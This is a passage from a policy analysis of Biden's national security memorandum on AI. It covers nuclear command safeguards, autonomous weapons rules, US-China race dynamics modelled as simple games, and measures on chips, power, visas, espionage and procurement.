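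The Pentagon's record is more limited. The Department of Defense wrote in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that it was developing guidance on the safeguards in both the civilian rules and NSM-25. It also reported that it had no waivers, referring only to waivers from the civilian rules. The statement predates the Framework's safeguards taking effect, so it doesn't show how often the Pentagon later waived them.

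No inventory or waiver total under the Framework appears to be public. Agencies never had to publish the inventories. The absence of waiver totals is more significant because the Framework required agencies to publish them every year, though it set no date for the first ones. The safeguards had applied for less than fourteen months when Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. As critics had predicted, outsiders cannot tell whether agencies granted no waivers or hundreds, or how carefully they tested their systems.

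A public dispute in early 2026, while the Framework was still in force, gives some indication of how much it mattered to the Pentagon's new leaders. Anthropic tried to keep the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon insisted on being free of any company policy that might limit "lawful military applications". The Framework offered Anthropic little help, because it banned neither use. The company was trying to secure by contract a limit on mass surveillance that the twelve organisations had asked the White House for in July 2024.

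## Nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and relations with China

The Framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, but it forbade agencies to take people out of decisions about nuclear war. Foreign governments had reason to care about both choices, because a rival deciding how fast to arm considers what the United States has ruled out as well as what it is building. In October 2024, Biden gave China's planners a lot of evidence of what the United States was building but only a little of what it had ruled out.

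### The ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions

The last of the White House's nine bans stops agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from any step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". A human is in the loop if the process cannot go forward without that person. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang explain in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that the phrase has traditionally meant people who check the information from warning and command systems, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch.

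The word "informing" extends the ban beyond automatic launch to earlier steps, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile. The word "terminate" extends it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

But agencies may still add AI to any of these steps as long as they keep the person in the loop. For example, software can search satellite data for missile launches and alert an officer. The ban sets no minimum time for checking the alert and does not require a second source of information, so an officer with thirty seconds and no other information would still meet the requirement. The phrase "with the intent or purpose", which weakens all nine bans, matters here because officers could gradually start approving whatever the software suggests without anyone having intended it.

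Klare and Liang point out that Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, had already promised the same policy in nearly the same words. The Framework turned that promise into a formal prohibition, and Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies could not get a waiver from it. But the United States gave up nothing new in 2024, so the ban is weak evidence that Biden would sacrifice an advantage over China for safety. Even the 2022 promise may not have been much of a sacrifice, since few presidents would want a machine to make nuclear decisions for them.

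### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. CSIS thought that the officials had probably discussed human control of nuclear weapons, and that Chinese analysts might see the Framework's ban as complementing past and future diplomacy. On 16 November, 23 days after the White House published the Framework, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

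The dates do not support the idea that the talks led to the ban and the ban led to the joint statement. Washington had held its position since 2022, so the Geneva talks cannot have produced it, and Sullivan said the two governments had been negotiating the statement for more than a year. The Framework may have helped at the end by showing that the United States would bind its own agencies, but there is no public evidence that it did.

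The statement was a bigger step for China than for the United States. The United States, Britain and France were among 60 countries that signed an earlier international statement on the subject (Future of Life Institute, 2025). China and Russia, the other two permanent members of the UN Security Council, did not sign it.

The two presidents' affirmation was also narrower than the American ban. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work of informing that decision, where AI is most likely to be useful and where a mistake could mislead a president who is fully in control. The two sides may also have meant different things by "control". *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found little clarity about what countries mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "human control", and concluded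 that the lack of a shared understanding was holding back progress.

Neither side could check the other's compliance, either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in this area because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that advises an officer may run on the same computer as software that replaces one. A joint statement of principle is therefore easier to reach than a treaty, but it is also less valuable.

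### Autonomous weapons

The Framework deferred to the Pentagon rules in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012, updated in January 2023 and revised again in 2026. The version in force in 2024 defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, could select and attack targets without further human action.

The directive did not ban such weapons, but it required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required realistic testing, and most new kinds of autonomous weapon needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive this review if the military need was urgent. Some systems were exempt from it, including certain weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision.

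"Appropriate" is flexible enough that an officer might exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then leave the weapon to find and strike targets by itself. American policy therefore allowed a person's judgment to come well before the strike, except with nuclear weapons, for which it required a person at every critical step.

The Framework did add one requirement, that military uses of AI "shall adhere to" the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States had promoted abroad. More than 40 countries had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration in November 2023, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. The declaration binds no country under international law, but the Framework made it compulsory for American agencies, so the White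 House could reasonably tell other governments that it was following its own advice.

### What a human in the loop cannot prevent

Less than three weeks after the memorandum, Klare and Liang wrote that the ban should remain American policy and that every other nuclear power should adopt it, but they called it only "a starting point". They described three dangers that would remain even if a human made every nuclear decision.

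One risk comes from the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, which share radars, satellites and communications. If AI helped officers plan a limited strike on an enemy's conventional forces, and its programmers or training data had given too little weight to the risk of escalation, the plan might include a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Even with humans approving every step, the enemy could then mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Klare and Liang note that the Pentagon's programme for linking its command networks listed integration with nuclear command, where "appropriate", as a main line of work.

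They also worried about the weapons a country keeps for retaliation. They expected missile submarines to stay hard to find for some time. Mobile missile launchers on land are easier to find, and swarms of drones, together with software that combines radar, satellite and electronic data, could make these launchers much more vulnerable. A country that feared losing its launchers might add warheads to missiles it could fire on warning of an attack, before it was sure the attack was real.

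The remaining danger is in the training data. Nobody has records of real nuclear wars to train a warning system on, so developers have to use simulations. A system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn signs that don't indicate a real nuclear attack, and raise a false alarm over a conventional strike. An enemy might also tamper with the training data.

They mainly proposed separating the systems that warn of an attack from those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so that a person would have to carry information from one to the other. Another article in War on the Rocks argued that governments should instead set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and hold every system to it. A numerical limit would be harder to evade than a requirement to keep a human "in the loop", but each system's probability would be hard to estimate because no accidental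 nuclear launch has ever happened.

These arguments count against the memorandum more than Klare and Liang said. Its most urgent demand was for the armed forces to adopt AI faster for conventional planning, surveillance and intelligence, the work that could endanger another country's launchers or command posts. Biden kept people in charge of American nuclear decisions, but the rest of his policy could have made a nuclear crisis more likely by giving China reason to fear for its own forces.

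### How defensive steps can feed a race

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. One country takes a step it regards as defensive. Its rival cannot be sure the step is defensive, so it responds, and the first country treats the response as proof that it was right to worry.

With mobile missile launchers, it might go like this:

1. The United States deploys software that searches satellite and radar data, meaning to spot preparations for an attack.
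2. The same software can find Chinese launchers, which a country planning to strike first would want to do. China cannot tell the two purposes apart.
3. China fears that it could lose its means of retaliation, so it builds more missiles and speeds up its own military AI.
4. American officials see the build-up and conclude that they have to move faster.

An arms race can happen without either government wanting a war, or even an advantage. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns of this kind of arms race. It adds that AI could also be stabilising if it gave leaders earlier warning and so more time to decide.

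A simple game shows why both countries might race even if both would prefer not to. In this table each country either races, by deploying AI as fast as it can, or holds back. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each pair lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

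If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. More generally, racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does if racing alone is better than mutual restraint and racing together is better than falling behind.

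The table leaves out any danger from the race itself. Suppose that AI built in a hurry might escape control or start a war, and that this costs each country 2 points whenever anyone races:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that broke it would get 2 instead of 3. The mutual race is also stable. A country that held back while its rival raced would get −2 instead of −1, because it would face the danger and also fall behind. With these numbers, a country does better on average by holding back only if its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Speeches about winning the century, which Brianna Rosen criticised, can therefore do harm even if they change nobody's capabilities, because they make the other side less likely to expect restraint.

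The danger could also be great enough to end the dilemma. If a second racer raised each country's loss from 2 points to more than 3, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

Restraint can survive in the first table as well if the countries face the same choice every year and can catch each other cheating. Suppose each holds back until it finds the other racing, and then races for good. A cheat gains 1 point a year until the rival finds out, and loses 2 points a year after that. If each country values next year 20% less than this year, cheating does not pay as long as

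0.8^k ≥ 1/3

where k is the number of years before the rival notices. Restraint holds if cheating stays hidden for four years and fails if it stays hidden for five.

This makes verification central to any agreement, and verification would be difficult for AI. Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. They also pointed out that AI has no international governance mechanisms like those for nuclear technology. The calculation also assumes that a side that cheats cannot win outright before its rival notices. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful think that a side could win this way in much less than four years.

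### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper published within months of the memorandum, that a race to build AI far more capable than humans would defeat its own purpose. Governments would race because they expected such a system to give its owner a decisive military advantage, but if it would, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack first. A system powerful enough to defeat any army might also be too powerful for its makers to control, and whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home. On this view, the second table describes the situation better than the first, and the task is to build enough trust for both countries to hold back.

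An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a similar result. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more enmity between them made disaster more likely, especially where taking risks mattered more than skill. Disaster also became more likely when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities. This complicates the case for openness between rivals, which may calm a race by showing that a competitor is keeping an agreement but may also speed it up by showing that the competitor is catching up.

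The opposing argument is that someone will build such systems anyway, and that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety work at the critical moment, whereas one only just ahead would have to rush. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* a few months before the memorandum. Sullivan's argument that an American advantage gives Washington leverage in negotiations also supports seeking a lead.

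This argument has some merit, because a government that is sure of staying ahead can delay a dangerous system and lose little by it. Neither of the tables above accounts for that. But a lead improves safety only if the leading country is willing to use it to slow down. The memorandum had no rule for deciding when the United States was far enough ahead to do so, and it left companies free to refuse tests. China can also see the lead but not what the United States plans to do with it, and if China responds by speeding up, there will be less time for safety work.

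### Reactions in China

Macao News' *Washington's national security memo on AI could intensify the tech war* (2024) summarised a South China Morning Post report in which analysts predicted that Beijing would respond by investing more in AI and pursuing self-reliance more urgently. Macao News also complained that Washington often criticised its rivals while ignoring its own rights violations, such as American police use of facial recognition. It did not mention the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions, which was the clearest act of restraint. The ban was in the Framework, so a reader who knew only the memorandum would have missed it and seen the push for leadership.

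The prediction fits the security dilemma, but it doesn't show that the memorandum made China speed up. The same article reported that China spent $20 billion on chip-making equipment in the first half of 2024, before Biden signed the memorandum. That was more than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined. The American chip controls of 2022 had also given China a far stronger reason to seek self-reliance than an order for American agencies to buy software faster. The memorandum probably confirmed what Chinese officials already believed about American intentions. It made them harder to persuade otherwise, which is a less serious fault than starting an arms race.

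The memorandum did leave some room for talks. The White House gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting American norms on AI, including guidance on dealing with competitors. The strategy was due in February 2025, after Biden had left office. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute had asked for more. The memorandum included very little on approaching rivals compared with its measures for outpacing them.

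### A treaty or a declaration

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, thought the United States should lead the way to binding treaties on military AI. He told Just Security that the memorandum was a positive step and that other countries should consider something similar. But he found its account of international law thin. The memorandum referred to international law in general and endorsed the Political Declaration, which deals only with the law of armed conflict and leaves out other areas, such as human rights law and the law on when a country may go to war. He also objected to the declaration's promise to "minimize" unintended bias, because human rights law requires countries to eliminate both intended and unintended discrimination.

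Chengeta proposed a general convention on military AI, with separate binding protocols for particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. Klare and Liang demanded binding rules that would require human oversight at all times and make a weapon shut itself off if it lost contact with its operators.

The case for the declaration is that it already existed and governments were willing to sign it. The War on the Rocks article that counted its signatories argued that military AI was still at an early stage, so the United States could make the world safer by stating its own policies clearly, seeking broad agreement and setting an example. A treaty takes years and may never bind the countries that matter most. Chengeta agreed that voluntary norms were valuable as steps towards wider governance, and objected only to treating them as the final answer.

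By November 2026, countries had still not agreed to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiations, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

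The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text weakened during the final night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that countries should "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

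The countries agreed on 21 November to have a group of experts draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to decide only afterwards whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

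The outcome supports those who thought a treaty unrealistic, but the United States helped to make it unrealistic. Chengeta had asked Washington to lead the effort, but Washington never tried, so nobody can say how far it would have got. American support might not have been enough in Geneva, since Russia appears to have been the last to hold out. Other countries could still write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, though perhaps without the main military powers. The Political Declaration has become harder to defend as a first step, because three years after announcing it the United States still preferred voluntary norms to a binding agreement.

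### Trump and Xi

The United States and China kept talking. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he called for keeping AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the two countries shared a risk but that competition remained a concern.

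The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a similar division between them. In 2024, by contrast, Americans had proposed ways to reduce risk and, according to Sullivan, the Chinese had been sceptical. Part of Xi's motive may well be that China is behind in the race and wants the United States to slow down, as a China hawk would argue. But that does not make his proposals bad for the United States, because in both tables above, mutual restraint is better for each country than a mutual race.

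On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The wording quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) applied this to "any military decisions".

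The agreement goes much further than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne and The News International both cite Bessent's own remarks as their source for it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work, and that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

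Bessent spoke the day before the Geneva conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, an outcome American diplomats had helped bring about. His statement and the diplomats' position are compatible if "involved" means very little. Under Directive 3000.09 as it stood in 2024, an officer could launch a weapon that then chose and attacked its own targets, and someone could still say a human had been involved in the decision. If Bessent meant that a person must approve each attack, the United States would have to give up weapons that the directive allowed.

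## Chips, power, talent and espionage: the views of China hawks and industry

Four groups of measures best support the view that the memorandum put winning the AI race first. Biden wanted to bring in foreign AI specialists faster, speed up permits for data centres and power, protect AI companies from foreign spies, and make it easier for the security agencies to buy AI. A president can do little in these areas without Congress, which controls the money, the number of visas and much of the law on government contracts.

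### Visas for AI specialists

To attract foreign AI specialists, Biden gave the National Security Advisor 90 days to bring agencies together to discuss faster visas for people working with "sensitive technologies". The agencies were to look for more resources to process applications, and to consider sending fewer applicants for an extra security check in Washington, which can add weeks or months. White House economists had 180 days to study the market for AI talent.

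Biden could have applications processed faster, but he could not raise the yearly limits that Congress has set on green cards and on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers.

Paul Scharre, in CNAS's commentary, called America's barriers to skilled immigrants its "biggest own-goal in the global AI competition", since attracting foreign talent is an advantage that China lacks. His colleague Constanza Vidal Bustamante expected objections from both parties because the passage on foreign talent mentioned developing talent at home only briefly and attached no measures to it. She also asked how officials would vet applicants, for whom Biden had required only "appropriate vetting". The memorandum does not specify whether ties to a rival country would count against an engineer, or how officials would weigh that risk against the need for the engineer's skills. Its next part does, however, list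 insiders and research collaborations among the ways that foreign states obtain American secrets.

The meeting on visas was due just after Biden left office. In September 2025, Trump, who was openly committed to winning the AI race, signed a proclamation that put a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B petitions. The charge made it more expensive to hire the people whom Scharre considered one of America's main advantages in the race.

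### Data centres and power

The public text of the memorandum orders no new restrictions on selling chips to China. Biden concentrated on building at home. He wanted the Chief of Staff's office to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables as well as data centres. The Energy Department had 180 days to start a pilot project on training and running frontier-scale models with computing and data spread across several sources. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated computing facilities. Several departments were also told to invest in AI under their existing powers and work out whether they needed new ones.

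Sullivan said in his speech that the country had to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" within a few years. CSIS compared this with the country's generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts. Adding 300 gigawatts would increase that by almost a quarter, and the United States had not built power plants at close to that pace for decades. CSIS added that the executive branch could do little to increase funding without a new budget law.

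Private companies could pay for much of the construction, but they could also build elsewhere. Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that delays in getting permits and power had already pushed investment towards data centres abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. She warned that companies might train more of their advanced models outside the United States.

The most concrete step came six days before Biden left office, in the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order that cites NSM-25. The order offered companies federal land for data centres. The companies would pay for everything, including a market rent, so Biden did not have to ask Congress for construction money. The Defense and Energy Departments were each to look for at least three sites by the end of February 2025 and announce the winning companies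 by the end of June. The target was to have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

They would also have to meet whichever of the following conditions the two departments judged to serve national security or the public interest. A company would have to bring enough new clean power to match its data centre's use hour by hour, and follow security standards for its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. It would also have to offer the government access, at market rates or better, to models developed on the site, and sign an agreement with AISI to cooperate on evaluating its models for national security risks.

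The memorandum had left testing voluntary. The infrastructure order required companies that leased federal land to cooperate with the testers. Companies could still avoid this condition by building on private land, so testing was not compulsory. But the order shows that Biden's staff were prepared to make something companies wanted conditional on safety measures, even in one of their policies most focused on competition.

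Trump at first left Biden's order in force, and in April 2025 his Energy Department listed 16 possible sites. He revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The replacement, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for data centre projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day, and Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists building AI infrastructure at home as one of the plan's three pillars. The Energy Department then went ahead with four of its sites. The aim of Biden's order survived, but companies no longer had to bring clean power or sign an agreement with the testers to get federal land.

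### Protection from foreign spies

Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of money and energy, but a thief can copy the finished weights onto a few drives. Egan pointed out that America's lead in computing power would be worthless if a rival could steal the models. Biden ordered the National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence to review the country's intelligence priorities within 90 days, so that spy agencies would get better at spotting threats to AI and chip companies. The Director also had 180 days to identify where a foreign state could disrupt the AI supply chain. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training methods or other secrets.

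Sullivan said that the new priorities would mean "more resources and more personnel", which Congress would have to keep funding. The larger gap was on the companies' side, because the memorandum offered them government help where necessary but did not require them to protect their models. Egan doubted that data centres could keep out the most capable state hackers without much more involvement from the security agencies. Some companies had trouble even with ordinary criminals. CSIS noted that in 2022 a criminal group broke into Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and took design information and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

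Earlier American policy caused some of the danger. Sam Howell of CNAS wrote that Chinese spying on the chip industry had intensified since the United States restricted chip exports, because theft was one way around the restrictions. Several large chip companies had reported unprecedented attempts to steal their designs. The controls may still have been worth it, but more attempted theft was a predictable result.

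Protecting models also serves safety, because a thief can strip out a stolen model's safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. The espionage measures are therefore consistent with putting either the race or safety first, though Biden's stated reason for them was to "maintain a lead". It is hard to know what became of the measures, because intelligence priorities are secret and outsiders cannot tell whether the review assigned more people to the work.

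### Easier purchasing

The working group on buying AI had until 22 May 2025 to send recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, the officials who oversee the government's purchasing rules. Biden wanted faster contracts, more weight on a product's technical quality, and simpler procedures so that companies without experienced contracting staff could compete. He also wanted agencies to share systems where they could. But the council only had to "consider proposing amendments", so it could have complied without changing any rules. It also could not change the purchasing laws that Congress had passed.

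In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake*, Castro asked why agencies that could fix these problems for AI had not already fixed them for cybersecurity or cloud computing. Emelia Probasco, a researcher quoted in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, thought the process for licensing generative AI was still too slow and that too few people in the armed forces had seen what it could do. She had studied one successful collaboration with technology companies, the Maven Smart System, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to greatly improve the way it directed artillery.

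Buying AI quickly could also make it hard for an agency to switch to something better. Biden wanted agencies to use compatible systems, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned that common standards could tie the government to particular models and developers.

The Pentagon did start buying on a larger scale. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The working group may have helped, but the Pentagon's new leaders wanted to move faster anyway, and no public evidence connects the contracts to the group's recommendations.

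### How much is a lead worth?

The memorandum says that the United States has "benefited from a head start in AI". Scharre thought this was "perhaps being charitable", because companies were releasing many capable models openly and so Chinese developers were not far behind. He wrote that the American lead "doesn't amount to much" if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

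Whether he is right depends on a number he did not give, which is how long China's armed forces take to adopt what Chinese companies develop. Suppose that American companies lead Chinese ones by L years, that the Pentagon takes A years to adopt American systems, and that the Chinese military takes C years to adopt Chinese ones. The American military is then ahead by

L + C − A years.

With a lead of two years and a Pentagon delay of five, the American military is ahead only if China's takes more than three years to adopt AI. With Scharre's least favourable figures, a lead of 18 months and a delay of ten years, China's military would have to take more than eight and a half years. Sam Bresnick, another CSET researcher, gave a reason why it might take less time. China's army makes decisions slowly because it is so centralised, and some Chinese defence experts hope that AI can make decisions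 for it, which is a strong motive to adopt AI quickly.

In this formula, cutting a year from the Pentagon's delay helps as much as gaining a year on Chinese companies. If the lead in models had shrunk to six months by October 2026, as Sullivan thought, a Pentagon that took five years to adopt new models would be ahead of China's military only if the latter took more than four and a half. Scharre's argument therefore makes measures on contracts and on approving software for secret networks look more urgent than those on visas or data centres. It assumes that newer systems are always better for military purposes.

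Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, wrote in the Just Security collection that the memorandum put too much weight on expensive frontier models, whose value for defence was uncertain, and that many of the most important military uses of AI so far had little to do with them. Bresnick likewise noted that the memorandum did not cover smaller models that run on drones. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, saw more use in frontier models. He told GZERO Media (2024) that older systems might find one kind of object in one kind of satellite image, while a frontier model could bring broad knowledge of the world to the same task.

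Later events favour Ball on cyberattacks, since the 2026 jump in hacking ability came from the newest general models. Drexel's complaint about other military uses is more convincing, because faster permits for giant data centres do little to help an army that needs thousands of cheap drones.

### Would limits hand China an advantage?

Drexel also objected that the United States talked to developing countries about norms and risks while China offered them skills, infrastructure and working systems. He thought China might gain more influence over the norms as a result. Castro agreed that this was the weakest part of the memorandum. He thought American appeals would not sway China and that the European Union's stricter rules could hurt American companies.

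But Washington's competitive measures could also make other countries wary of American technology. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS wrote that American controls on who could import advanced chips had raised fears that the United States would decide which countries got AI. Several governments were therefore trying to depend less on American technology. A country that worries about being cut off may prefer a Chinese supplier even if the American product is better.

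Brandon Pugh worried about the US placing limits on itself that China would not follow. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists of forbidden and high-impact uses in case they ruled out something valuable. He was also uneasy that much of the work would go through the Commerce Department, which is not a security agency.

Pugh is surely right about China, but a limit helps a rival only if it stops the United States from doing something useful. An army benefits from finding out in testing that its software mistakes lorries for tanks, whatever China does. A ban on targeting people solely for their political speech gives up no military advantage. His argument is strongest when applied to safeguards that delay a good system while a rival deploys its own, but agencies could waive those.

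Pugh's own institute, the R Street Institute, was more enthusiastic than he was. In a separate analysis, it called the memorandum "a significant and strategic milestone" and thought it aimed to avoid overregulation and bureaucratic delay. Ball found the memorandum fairly comprehensive and criticized only Biden's wider efforts to rein in AI, which he feared would slow businesses down.

Castro welcomed the memorandum as a reminder of what was at stake in the race, but he wrote that American regulators were one of the biggest dangers to American leadership, a threat the memorandum had missed. Their antitrust cases could break up large technology companies, he argued, and their investigations could weaken chipmakers. The White House believed nearly the opposite. It told agencies to promote competition among their suppliers, and the infrastructure order required officials to ask the Attorney General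 how each choice of company would affect the market. Both sides wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about whether a few very large companies or many rivals would do it faster.

Republicans in Congress had mostly been attacking the 2023 order and proposed AI laws. In the summer of 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued in the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* that the regulation his opponents wanted would put the United States behind China. He also tried to make agencies get approval from both houses of Congress before signing international agreements on AI. Communications Daily (2024) reported that this failed, with one Republican, Senator Young, voting against it. The committee did pass a bill authorising AISI to develop voluntary standards. It used a voice vote, which does not record who supported the bill, but the hostility to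 Biden's AI policy evidently had limits.

Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the day of the memorandum that he was "heartened" that the administration was advancing AI capabilities while promoting strong governance (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intelligence Chairman Mark R. Warner on President Biden’s National Security Memorandum*, 2024).

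### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a much more competitive policy than the memorandum's. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

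The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for defence orders. Chipmakers and manufacturers of power equipment would then have had to fill the AI programme's orders before those of their other customers.

The commission's definition of AGI covers both systems "as good as or better than" humans in every kind of thinking and systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would need to know which one it was paying for, because a system far more capable than its makers is much harder to control. The recommendation also includes no safety tests. Biden had not set a goal of building AGI first, and he had put testing frontier models under the same objective as visas and data centres.

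The U.S.-China commission's report came out less than a month after the memorandum, but it was current only as of 11 October 2024, before Biden signed, so it was not a verdict on the memorandum. It does show how much further some China hawks wanted to go. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that China's progress towards AGI could shift the balance of power, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. The panel gave no specific funding plan, the same article noted. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the panel's proposal the following February in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

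Chilukuri had already explained why the comparison with the 1940s was poor. A few government laboratories had led the work on the atomic bomb, but several private companies were now building frontier models and selling them mostly to other private companies and foreign governments. A president who wanted a Manhattan Project would have to take over the companies' work or pay them to do it faster, and the commission chose the second option.

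### What the companies said and did

OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, called the memorandum "an important step forward" in a statement published the same day, and agreed that more chips, power and data centres were essential to American leadership. It said its policies forbade using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It was already working with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on cyber defence, and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on biology. It hoped to do more for the government, for example in logistics, translation and reducing civilian harm, and to help set the norms for such work.

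OpenAI had much to gain from the memorandum, which promised easier sales to the government and help with getting electricity, hiring foreign staff and guarding against spies. A week earlier, Lazzaro (2024) had reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company was seeking military and national security customers. OpenAI's statement praised the guardrails on the government's use of AI but did not mention government testing of frontier models, though the company had agreed to such tests in August.

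Two of its rivals made their own arrangements within two weeks. On 4 November Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and their contractors, could use its Llama models, whose terms otherwise prohibited military use. On 7 November Anthropic said it would provide its Claude models to intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Deals with several partners usually take longer than two weeks to negotiate, so the memorandum probably did not cause them, though it showed the companies that the White House approved.

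One weakness in the measures against espionage is that Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so nobody needs to steal them. A few days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for their own purposes. Because Meta gave the models away, it had less to gain from direct sales than OpenAI or Anthropic. But some China hawks wanted to restrict open models, so Meta had good reason to show that these models helped the United States.

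One reply to suspicion about the companies' motives is that the government needed them regardless. Probasco wrote that American companies were making the most powerful generative AI, and that the government saw them as a strategic asset it had to protect. Justin Hendrix, a critic of the memorandum, described the same dependence with less approval, writing that the government was "a facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer" and did not command the technology.

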